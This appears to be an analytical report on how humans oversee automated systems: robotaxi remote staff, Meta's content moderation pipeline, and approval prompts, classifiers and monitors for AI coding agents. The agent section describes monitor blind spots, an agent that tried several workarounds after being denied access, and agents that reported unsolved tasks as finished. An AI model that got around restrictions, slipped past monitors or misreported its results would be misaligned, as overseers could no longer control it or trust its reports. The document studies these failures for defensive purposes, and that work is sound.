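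Counting takeovers can encourage companies to delay them. California required companies to report every year how often their systems disengaged or operators took over. The NTSB cites a criticism that a company could improve its figures by making the system stay in control for longer. Operators would then receive fewer takeover requests, and receive them later.

### Monitors without pedals

When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat instead of the driver's seat. The monitor could make the car pull over or stop, but had no pedals. Someone in that seat sees almost everything a driver sees but can do much less about it. For example, they can notice and stop a car that is heading the wrong way down an empty street, but may be unable to swerve to avoid a collision.

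Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car themselves, and some of its robotaxis have crashed while staff were driving them remotely. A remote driver is no longer checking the software and has to notice everything an ordinary driver would, but only through cameras and a data connection. They may also take over in the middle of a situation the software couldn't handle, with only a few moments to understand it.

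Companies must report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. For many months, Tesla withheld the written narratives of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. The public could still see details such as the date, the city, the speed and what the car had hit, but not whether the monitor noticed the danger or tried to stop the car, or whether a remote driver was in control. Without such narratives, outsiders can't tell which errors monitors missed and which they saw but couldn't correct.

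### What Waymo's remote staff see

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. They can send questions to remote assistance agents, who answer or suggest what to do while the car does the driving. This is referral, and the car's software determines when to send a question and what to ask.

The question put to remote staff can be narrow. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, at least one before the agent replied.

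The car referred the right case to a person, who had a clear duty and got it wrong. Waymo had already tried to fix a similar error in software. A month before the January incident, it said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. After the January incident, any measure of how well Waymo's cars handle school buses has to cover both its software and its agents' answers. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote operators.

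Agents also act after something has gone wrong. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, the car braked by itself. An agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries.

None of these tasks involves watching the road continuously. That is sensible when the software can detect that it might make an error, since one agent can help many cars and a stopped car can wait for an answer. But a car that doesn't recognise a hazard won't send a request for help. Waymo's problems on freeways seem to mostly involve hazards the car didn't recognise.

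Waymo described the first of these problems in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Either error could have happened without the software registering enough uncertainty to request help, and Waymo doesn't say in the report whether any of the 13 cars did request it.

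The remedy relied mostly on software and planning. Waymo updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when they might be in one. It also changed its operations to avoid planned closures. For remote staff, it promised "more Remote Assistance capability" if a car entered a freeway construction zone, so their new role, as described, begins after the car is already inside.

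Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

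Waymo said that the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions and were largely isolated. It also says that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A fleet can have a very good overall record and still have a serious problem with one kind of error, especially a rare one such as driving into a closed lane. The DMV found that the incursions recurred despite Waymo's earlier fixes, so the November cases are hard to dismiss as bad luck.

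Remote staff might cover part of the gap if someone watched the whole fleet. Seven cars drove into construction on one day in May, and three entered the same closure in November. If the cars arrived one after another, a person who saw the first could have kept the rest away. Waymo's safety committee did look across cars, and it restricted freeway driving after both the April and May incidents, but each time it met the day after the last incident in the group. The forty small refunds were a similar problem, though the shop had a month to notice them and Waymo may have had only minutes.

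Watching each car separately would be harder. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 950 feet in ten seconds, so an agent who needed ten seconds to understand the scene and answer would usually be too late to keep it out of a closed lane. Stopping on a freeway to wait for the answer would be dangerous in itself. Status reports from the car might not help either, because a car that has mistaken a closed lane for an open one can report that everything is fine. (In 2019 California already required companies to monitor the status of driverless test cars remotely and continuously, according to the NTSB.)

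The DMV's conditions leave the software responsible for catching hazards. Potter reports that before the DMV reopens the freeways to driverless cars, it wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Unlike the remote agents, a specialist can see a closed lane even if the car hasn't requested help, and can brake before the car enters it.

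## Content moderation, where people see only what is referred to them

The people who review posts for Facebook and Instagram are in a similar position to Waymo's remote staff. They judge what software or other users send them and never see most of the rest. Meta, which owns both platforms, could hardly have people review everything. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on the two platforms in three months. Rosen (2019), a company vice-president, put the number of reviewers at about 15,000 in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. To review 200 billion pieces in a quarter, each of them would have to look at about 200,000 every working day.

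### A post's route to a reviewer

In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. The Polish text, under the words "spring cleaning", described curtains that hang themselves, and the user's profile included the words "I am a transphobe". Meta left the post up. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up in 2020 to review disputed moderation decisions, later overturned that decision.

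The table lists the steps a post can go through and the errors that can still reach a person at each one.

| Step | Errors that can still reach a person | Errors that usually go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks the post | Posts it is unsure about | Harmful posts it passes, if nobody reports them |
| A user reports the post | Harm that somebody noticed and objected to | Harm seen only by people who don't mind it |
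| Software ranks the cases | Those it rates as severe, fast-spreading or likely violations | Reports it closes by itself |
| A reviewer judges the case | Violations the reviewer recognises, or passes to specialists | Harm the reviewer takes for acceptable |
| Specialists judge the case | Violations of rules that only they may enforce | Cases nobody sends them |
| Someone appeals | Wrong decisions that somebody contests | Wrong decisions that nobody contests, or appeals that software rejects |

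Software first compares images and videos with banks of items that reviewers have already judged, and estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. Meta says that software settles the clear cases, while people review those with unclear wording or images that depend on context. Referral by confidence has the usual weakness that people don't see the mistakes the software makes confidently, and the curtain post was one of these. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, Meta's software missed the reference to suicide, the support for the deaths of trans people and the statement in the profile.

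Eleven users reported the post a total of twelve times. But a report doesn't necessarily reach a person, because software alone decides whether to act on posts it can analyse. Meta sensibly does this because reviewers used to spend most of their time on reported posts, many trivial or clearly harmless, and too little on the worst content.

Software ranks the remaining cases by severity, by how fast the content is spreading and by how likely it is to break the rules. Suppose it multiplied the three. A violent video with a severity of 10, 50,000 expected views and a 60% likelihood would score 300,000. A post like the curtain, which had fewer than 50 reactions, might also have a severity of 10, but with 500 expected views and a 10% likelihood it would score 500. If the software detected the coded language and raised the likelihood to 95%, the score would still be only 4,750. Such a ranking sends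 reviewers to the posts that can do the most harm in total, so a cruel post with a small audience has to wait.

Meta's systems closed ten of the twelve reports about the curtain post without human review. The two that reached reviewers were about suicide and self-injury, and the reviewers found no violation. They missed the error too, but none of them read a report that called the post hate speech. The digital rights group EFF says the failure to send such posts to human reviewers is common and got worse when Meta reduced the number of moderators during the pandemic.

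Even a reviewer who recognises a violation may lack the authority to remove it. In a 2025 case, the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to promote an online game in an AI-manipulated video. According to the Oversight Board's *New Case on Scams Features AI Video of Brazilian Soccer Legend Ronaldo*, only Meta's specialist "escalation" teams could remove content under the rule against this kind of impersonation, because enforcing it takes extra context. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough* reports that users flagged the advertisement as a scam more than 50 times and that the post had more than 600,000 views. The Oversight Board thought Meta was probably letting a lot of scams through to avoid removing a few genuine celebrity endorsements.

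### Who complains about which errors

When Meta wrongly removes a post, the author usually finds out and has a reason to object. In February 2024, people sent Meta more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten used a new option to explain the context. Of those, a third said the post was a joke and a fifth said it was meant to raise awareness. Some were surely lying, but a reviewer who reads the explanation has evidence that the software didn't have.

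Nobody is notified when Meta leaves a harmful post up. A woman whose face appears in a faked nude may not know that the picture exists. The Oversight Board looked at two such pictures, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had seen news coverage of the American picture, so it had added the picture to a bank that software uses to catch copies. It added the Indian picture, which had no coverage, only after the Board asked. People who aren't famous can't count on journalists. In a later case, reported in Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*, the Board concluded from Meta's answers that the only practical way for such people to establish that they hadn't consented was to report the content themselves.

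Appeals can correct individual errors without fixing their cause. A reviewer once mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to Meta's bank of forbidden images, and software then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board. Someone was responsible for each appeal, but apparently nobody had an effective duty to notice that about 210 successful appeals concerned the same picture.

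Some appeals never reach a person. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence threshold at which its software removed several kinds of content from Israel and Gaza. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but removes more posts that break no rules. The software removed a post showing the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal based on a classifier score, without a person reviewing either decision.

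Referral rules can improve, though. Meta's software once removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, even though the post had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. Meta then changed the software to recognise such context. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent reviewers 2,500 pieces of content that the software would previously have removed.

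### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and nobody reported it during that time. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began, 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, by which time it had about 4,000 views, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019).

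Facebook's software didn't flag the video. Rosen explains that a classifier needs many thousands of examples, and that videos of this kind are rare. They also look like harmless video game footage. If the software had flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers could have missed the real attack among them.

That left the viewers to report it. Even if each view had a one in a hundred chance of leading to a report, there was about a 13% chance that 200 views would produce none. The real chance per view may have been lower, since people who keep watching such a broadcast may be less likely to report it.

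Facebook gave priority to reports about live videos, because reviewers might still be able to alert the emergency services. In 2018 it extended this priority to videos that had been live in the past few hours, but only if a user reported them for suicide. Users reported the Christchurch video for other reasons, so it went through different procedures.

A wider rule couldn't have stopped the broadcast, which was over when the first report arrived, but it might have brought the recording down sooner. At least 3,800 of the 4,000 views came after the broadcast ended. Rosen doesn't say when a reviewer opened the first report, so the number of views a faster review would have prevented is unknown. A wider rule might not have stopped the copies, because a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on another site before anyone alerted Facebook. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed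 about 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of them at upload, and found more than 800 visibly different versions.

The fast route had a reasonable purpose, since someone who has just broadcast a suicide attempt may still be alive, but people wounded in a shooting may be too. Facebook had decided which reports were urgent by the reason the user gave, when the urgency came from the chance that somebody was still in danger. After the attack, it said it was re-examining the rule to cover more categories.

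Some people suggested delaying live broadcasts, as television stations sometimes do. Rosen replied that there were millions of broadcasts a day and that a delay would only make user reports arrive later. The reply is convincing if nobody watches during the delay, because a delay alone doesn't make anyone responsible for detecting problems.

### Leaving lesser violations to users

In January 2025, Meta began to rely more on user reports to find less severe violations, while still looking proactively for illegal content and severe violations. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta also switched off some error-prone systems and raised the confidence threshold at which others removed posts. It kept more protection for teenagers,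 including automatically hiding bullying.

This policy makes users responsible for detecting many lesser violations, although none of them has agreed to do it and nobody checks how well they do it. If the members of a private group spend months mocking a colleague who isn't in it, only they can report the posts, and they have little reason to because they enjoy them.

Meta estimated that its mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. It also acted on less content in several policy areas, and found a smaller share of that content before users reported it. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. The digital rights group SMEX argued that the fall in mistakes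 came partly from looking for fewer violations. That is probably right, since a system that removes fewer borderline posts has fewer chances to remove one by mistake, but Meta also improved some of its classifiers.

It is harder to say whether more harm got through. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. Meta's own estimates of prevalence, or how common violating content is on its platforms, stayed mostly flat in the first quarter, which doesn't fit a general collapse. Two categories did rise on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) also attributed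 another rise partly to that work.

### Handing review to language models

By early 2025, Meta was also using language models to take posts out of human review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but it may add to the mistakes that models make confidently and reviewers never see.

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much more enforcement during the next few years. They would handle repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. Meta would rely less on outside vendors, which Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) says include Accenture. People would write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the most complex, high-impact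 decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta reportedly planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

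Meta has published or confirmed several results that favour the new systems, under quite different conditions.

| Result | Conditions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much adult sexual solicitation caught, with over 60% fewer mistakes | Early test against human review teams | How the systems do on other violations |
| 5,000 scam attempts a day found and stopped | Early test; no review team had caught these | How many scams both missed |
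| Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Early test | Fakes that nobody reported, and people who aren't celebrities |
| 7% fewer views of ads with scams and other serious violations | Wider test of one system | Scams outside advertising |
| 13% fewer errors and 10% more violations found | Internal tests against people | Which errors and which languages |

Given these results, the AI is probably better than ordinary reviewers at several of the tasks. It can also detect patterns that people miss. In one test it stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which alone would have looked harmless to a reviewer.

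Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers, and lets a system take the lead only after it has consistently beaten existing methods in every test. This is a good rule for errors that experienced reviewers can recognise, but it is less useful for errors they share with the software. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the models learn from past human decisions. If those decisions include verdicts like the one on the curtain, a model may learn to pass similar posts.

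### What the figures count

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures describe the working platforms, not a test. Precision is the share of removals that were correct:

precision = correct removals ÷ all removals.

If Meta removes 1,000 posts and 910 of them broke the rules, its precision is 91%, whether it missed another 100 rule-breaking posts or another 100,000. Meta caught 90% of the rule-breaking posts in the first case and less than 1% in the second.

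Prevalence does count missed harm, because Meta estimates it by labelling samples of content. Reviewers usually see only what is referred to them, but a person labelling a sample may see a harmful post that no user reported and no software flagged. However, an average for a whole platform can hide a serious problem in one language or one small group. The estimate also depends on who labels the samples. Meta attributed part of the rise in its figures for nudity and violence in late 2025 to changes in reviewer training that affected labelling.

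Meta said in March 2026, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it would use AI to help measure prevalence from its next reports onwards. In the next figures, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but the new way of measuring could also explain some of the fall. If similar models remove posts and label the samples used to measure prevalence, a kind of harm that neither recognises will be neither removed nor counted.

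The figure for violent and graphic content on Facebook, by contrast, roughly tripled, from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta has at various times cited real-world events, more sharing, its efforts to avoid mistakes and changes in labelling. Because these causes are mixed together, the figures can't show how much of the increase came from relying less on automated detection.

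Critics inside Meta say the company is moving too fast. According to heise online, they say that its models block or hide harmless posts and that it lacks adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects this criticism. It also denies that it is replacing reviewers to help pay for its investments in AI, and says the purpose is better quality. It adds that people remain in charge of the hardest decisions, that it keeps monitoring every model after release, and that users can still report posts and appeal.

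The Oversight Board is more welcoming of AI moderation than the insiders. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, expect that AI could wrongly remove less speech, work better in neglected languages and spare people from looking at horrible material. They also warn that it still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they urge Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*, reports that in September 2026 the Board asked Meta to prioritise AI-generated content when users report it. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces a study of how such systems should send cases to people. The Board has confidential early access to Meta's system for this study.

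### The European right to complain

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a separate law from the AI Act, requires platforms to involve people in handling complaints. Article 20 gives users at least six months to challenge a platform's decision, free of charge. Users can complain when a platform removes their posts or suspends their accounts, and people who reported content as illegal can complain if the platform left it up. The platform must have suitably qualified staff supervise its decisions on these complaints, and it may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

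If the Act had covered the Al-Shifa appeal, software alone couldn't lawfully have rejected it. But Article 20 doesn't specify how much a person must do, and an overloaded employee could approve answers that software drafted as a formality. A regulator might well decide that this isn't real supervision.

The staffing rule also applies only to complaints. Software can still remove a post or dismiss a report by itself, and no person has to review the decision until somebody contests it. The six months begin when the platform tells the user its decision. If nobody reports a harmful post, there is no decision for anyone to contest. Someone who reports a post that breaks only the platform's own rules may also have no right to complain, because the notices the Act describes concern illegal content.

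Article 20 also doesn't require anyone to look for a pattern across complaints. A platform could have a qualified person read every appeal about the Colombian cartoon and restore every copy on time, but still leave the original in the bank, so that the next copy is removed too.

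## AI agents, approval prompts and automated monitors

An AI agent with access to a company's computers can permanently delete files, whereas a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake. It therefore makes sense to check an agent's actions before they happen. But a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and someone who read them all carefully would have little time for other work. Companies that build agents divide the checking between people and software in three main ways.

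| Design | What the software must notice | What a person must notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Nothing | Every dangerous action | Before the action |
| Classifier with a fallback | Dangerous actions | Whether to allow what the classifier keeps blocking | Before the action |
| Review of finished sessions | Signs of misconduct in the record | Whether a flagged session is a real problem | After the session |

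A company can use approval prompts and automated monitors together. Most published figures on them come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which built the systems the figures describe.

### Approving each action

An approval prompt asks a person to permit an agent's action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to show one by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In theory, the user had an effective duty to detect every dangerous action, because each action was shown on the screen and did not run until they answered.

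Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they weren't reading the prompts, since a perfect overseer would approve 98% of commands if only 2% were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to one command among dozens, though part of the difference may be taste, because a plan is written in ordinary language and gives people more to disagree with.

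Many users also get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. Someone who writes a broad rule to stop one annoying prompt may not realise that it also leaves many other actions unchecked.

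### A classifier in the user's place

In auto mode, a classifier handles the approvals. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex has a similar automatic review mode, and Cursor's *run modes* describes a classifier that reviews higher-risk calls by the company's coding agent.

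The classifier doesn't see everything. As Anthropic explains, reading and searching files need no approval, and nor do edits inside the project, since the user can review those later and undo them. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. It looks at what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but not at the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't sway it. Its default rules, more than twenty of them, fall into four groups:

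- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging
- using things the agent has no reason to trust or no permission to use, such as passwords it happens to find
- skipping a review, or interfering with systems and jobs that other people depend on

An agent might do one of these things because it is overeager, meaning it understands the task but goes further than the user would allow. It might also make an honest mistake, follow instructions someone has hidden in a file, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to the first two causes, because it had real examples of them.

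When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts, or stops if there is nobody to ask. The user therefore now deals only with referrals. As with referral by confidence, the user is never told about a dangerous action that the classifier allows.

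Anthropic published error rates for the classifier in March 2026. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The classifier runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower check of whatever the first one flagged. The first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions, or about 850 instead of 40, but would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager ones. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

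The 17% is a rough figure because it represents about nine actions from a small sample, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so it couldn't include overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Users can judge this better than the classifier because they know what they meant. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and says it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

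### The study of 1,053 testers

Few people review every action carefully, and the August announcement describes an experiment that measured how often they block a dangerous one. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The dangerous command would not have run even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones.

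The table shows how the two overlapped. Anthropic gives the totals, the 800 and the 6, and the rest follows by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If testers had also checked everything that auto mode allowed, the two layers together would have caught 943 commands instead of 937, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 rather than 6, so here too the person and the machine seem to have missed some of the same errors.

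Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. People would probably answer prompts better if they saw fewer of them, which is a reason to refer only a few actions to them. But a prompt that appears after three blocked actions may reach a user who has been doing something else for an hour.

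The testers had little reason to care about the answer. They weren't working on their own code, they had nothing to lose if the command ran, and Anthropic doesn't say whether their pay depended on catching anything. A developer whose own customer records were at risk might read more carefully, but probably not much more, since real users approve 97% of prompts and often switch them off.

The result also depends on which commands were used. Anthropic doesn't list them, but if they were clearly dangerous, the danger was probably visible in the command itself. In March, the classifier had more trouble with real cases in which the user's consent was unclear. Users should do best in those cases, but the experiment provides little evidence about them. A tester who refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands.

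Auto mode is therefore very likely better than the average user at stopping blatantly dangerous commands. The experiment doesn't show that it is better than an attentive developer who knows the project.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment's results, but a model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own modes. If people keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises for production systems, the manual sessions would contain more harm even if both methods worked equally well.

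In a third test, by a firm called Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. The classifier can account for little of that result, because only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no safeguards at all.

### Reading the record afterwards

OpenAI applies the third design to the coding agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) summarises the company's March 2026 account. When a session ends, an automated monitor running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record, including the agent's reasoning. It looks for conduct that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes, it assigns any suspicious session a category and severity level and alerts staff.

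The monitor checked tens of millions of sessions in five months. It gave no real session the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that coherently schemes against its users. It rated about 1,000 sessions moderate, and staff on the safety oversight and security teams reviewed them. That is roughly seven a day, few enough for someone to read each one properly. Many came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, which may also have kept the reviewers in practice.

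The monitor can also help fix the cause of a problem. In one flagged session, an agent that had been denied access to something tried several ways around the restriction before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged these workarounds and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less common but didn't stop.

The monitor covers all but less than 0.1% of traffic, and the exceptions are mostly in unusual or local set-ups. That is excellent coverage, but 0.1% of 20 million sessions would still be 20,000, and unusual set-ups may be more likely than most to go wrong.

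Coverage only shows that the monitor read the record. The evidence on what it detects is much weaker. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported through other channels, and found others that people would probably have missed. A monitor could do both and still miss most misbehavior. Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions. The problem is obvious in 100 of them, and employees report 40 of these. If the monitor flags all 100 obvious cases and 90 of the 900 subtle ones, it catches every incident employees reported and another 150, but misses 810.

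Employees report the incidents they notice, not a random sample, which makes the agreement less informative. It does show that the monitor doesn't overlook things any user can see. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real use. The monitor got a perfect score on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI says the test is easier than real use in several ways.

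Staff see only the sessions that the monitor flags. This protects employees' privacy, and nobody could read tens of millions of records. But it also means nobody routinely samples the sessions the monitor passes, the way Meta's labellers sample posts, so a kind of misconduct that it always misses could go undetected.

### Errors that none of the designs assigns

All three designs check for actions the agent shouldn't have taken, but several kinds of failure involve no such action, or only ones that don't stand out.

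| Error class | Approval prompts | Auto mode | Review of finished sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong result | Nothing dangerous to refuse | Not covered by the rules | No misconduct to flag |
| Harm spread over many harmless steps | Each step looks fine | Decides one action at a time | Possible within a session, harder across several |
| Something the agent failed to do | No prompt appears | No action to block | Only if the record shows the gap |
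| Irreversible damage in seconds | User, if a prompt appears | Classifier | Too late to prevent it |

Plausible but wrong results are probably the most common of these. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that handed in finished work in every trial on a set of 50 coding tasks, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of the trials. An agent can produce a wrong program through actions that are each harmless, such as editing files, running tests and reporting that it has finished. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, on the assumption that somebody will look at them later.

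Harm can also build up from steps that are individually acceptable. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to remove duplicates from its customer list every night. The agent deletes 25 records each time, but five of them belong to real customers with similar names. The user asked for deletions, so there is no reason to refuse any one of them, and each night's session looks like the one before. After 80 nights the shop has lost 400 customers from its list. A classifier that can see the earlier actions in a session may notice an unusual number of deletions in one night, but 25 isn't unusual.

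A failure to act, such as not backing up the list first, is as hard to see here as a wrongly refused refund.

In each case the duty falls by default on whoever receives the agent's work, because nobody else is left to take it on. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say this explicitly.

### What users check

Two studies looked at what those people do in practice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most of them used coding agents every day, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

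They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most looked at its reasoning only when something prompted them to, such as a task taking unusually long. They put their effort into preparation and review. Before the agent started, they wrote instructions, set limits on what it could delete, and worked out a plan with it. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often using shortcuts such as trusting a good plan or passing tests.

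How closely developers checked the code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Developers were also more trusting when they knew less. One who had released a feature in a programming language they barely knew reported reading every line, but admitted to being a poor judge of the language. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, though agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

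Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. One reason is that an agent asked to fix one problem may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again. The interviews didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers also tended to give their agents small tasks, which are easier to review than a job that runs all night.

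*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports error counts from three studies of 12 people each. Participants used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, each action and regular screenshots.

In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the basket, but the basket contained two.

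The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People spotted 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the exact difference is unreliable, but the participants' explanations also suggest that the flowchart helped less. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow reasonable steps and still misread a price on the page.

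In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary interface with a new one that included the list of requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with the new interface, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much with 12 participants. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, the new interface made them more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6).

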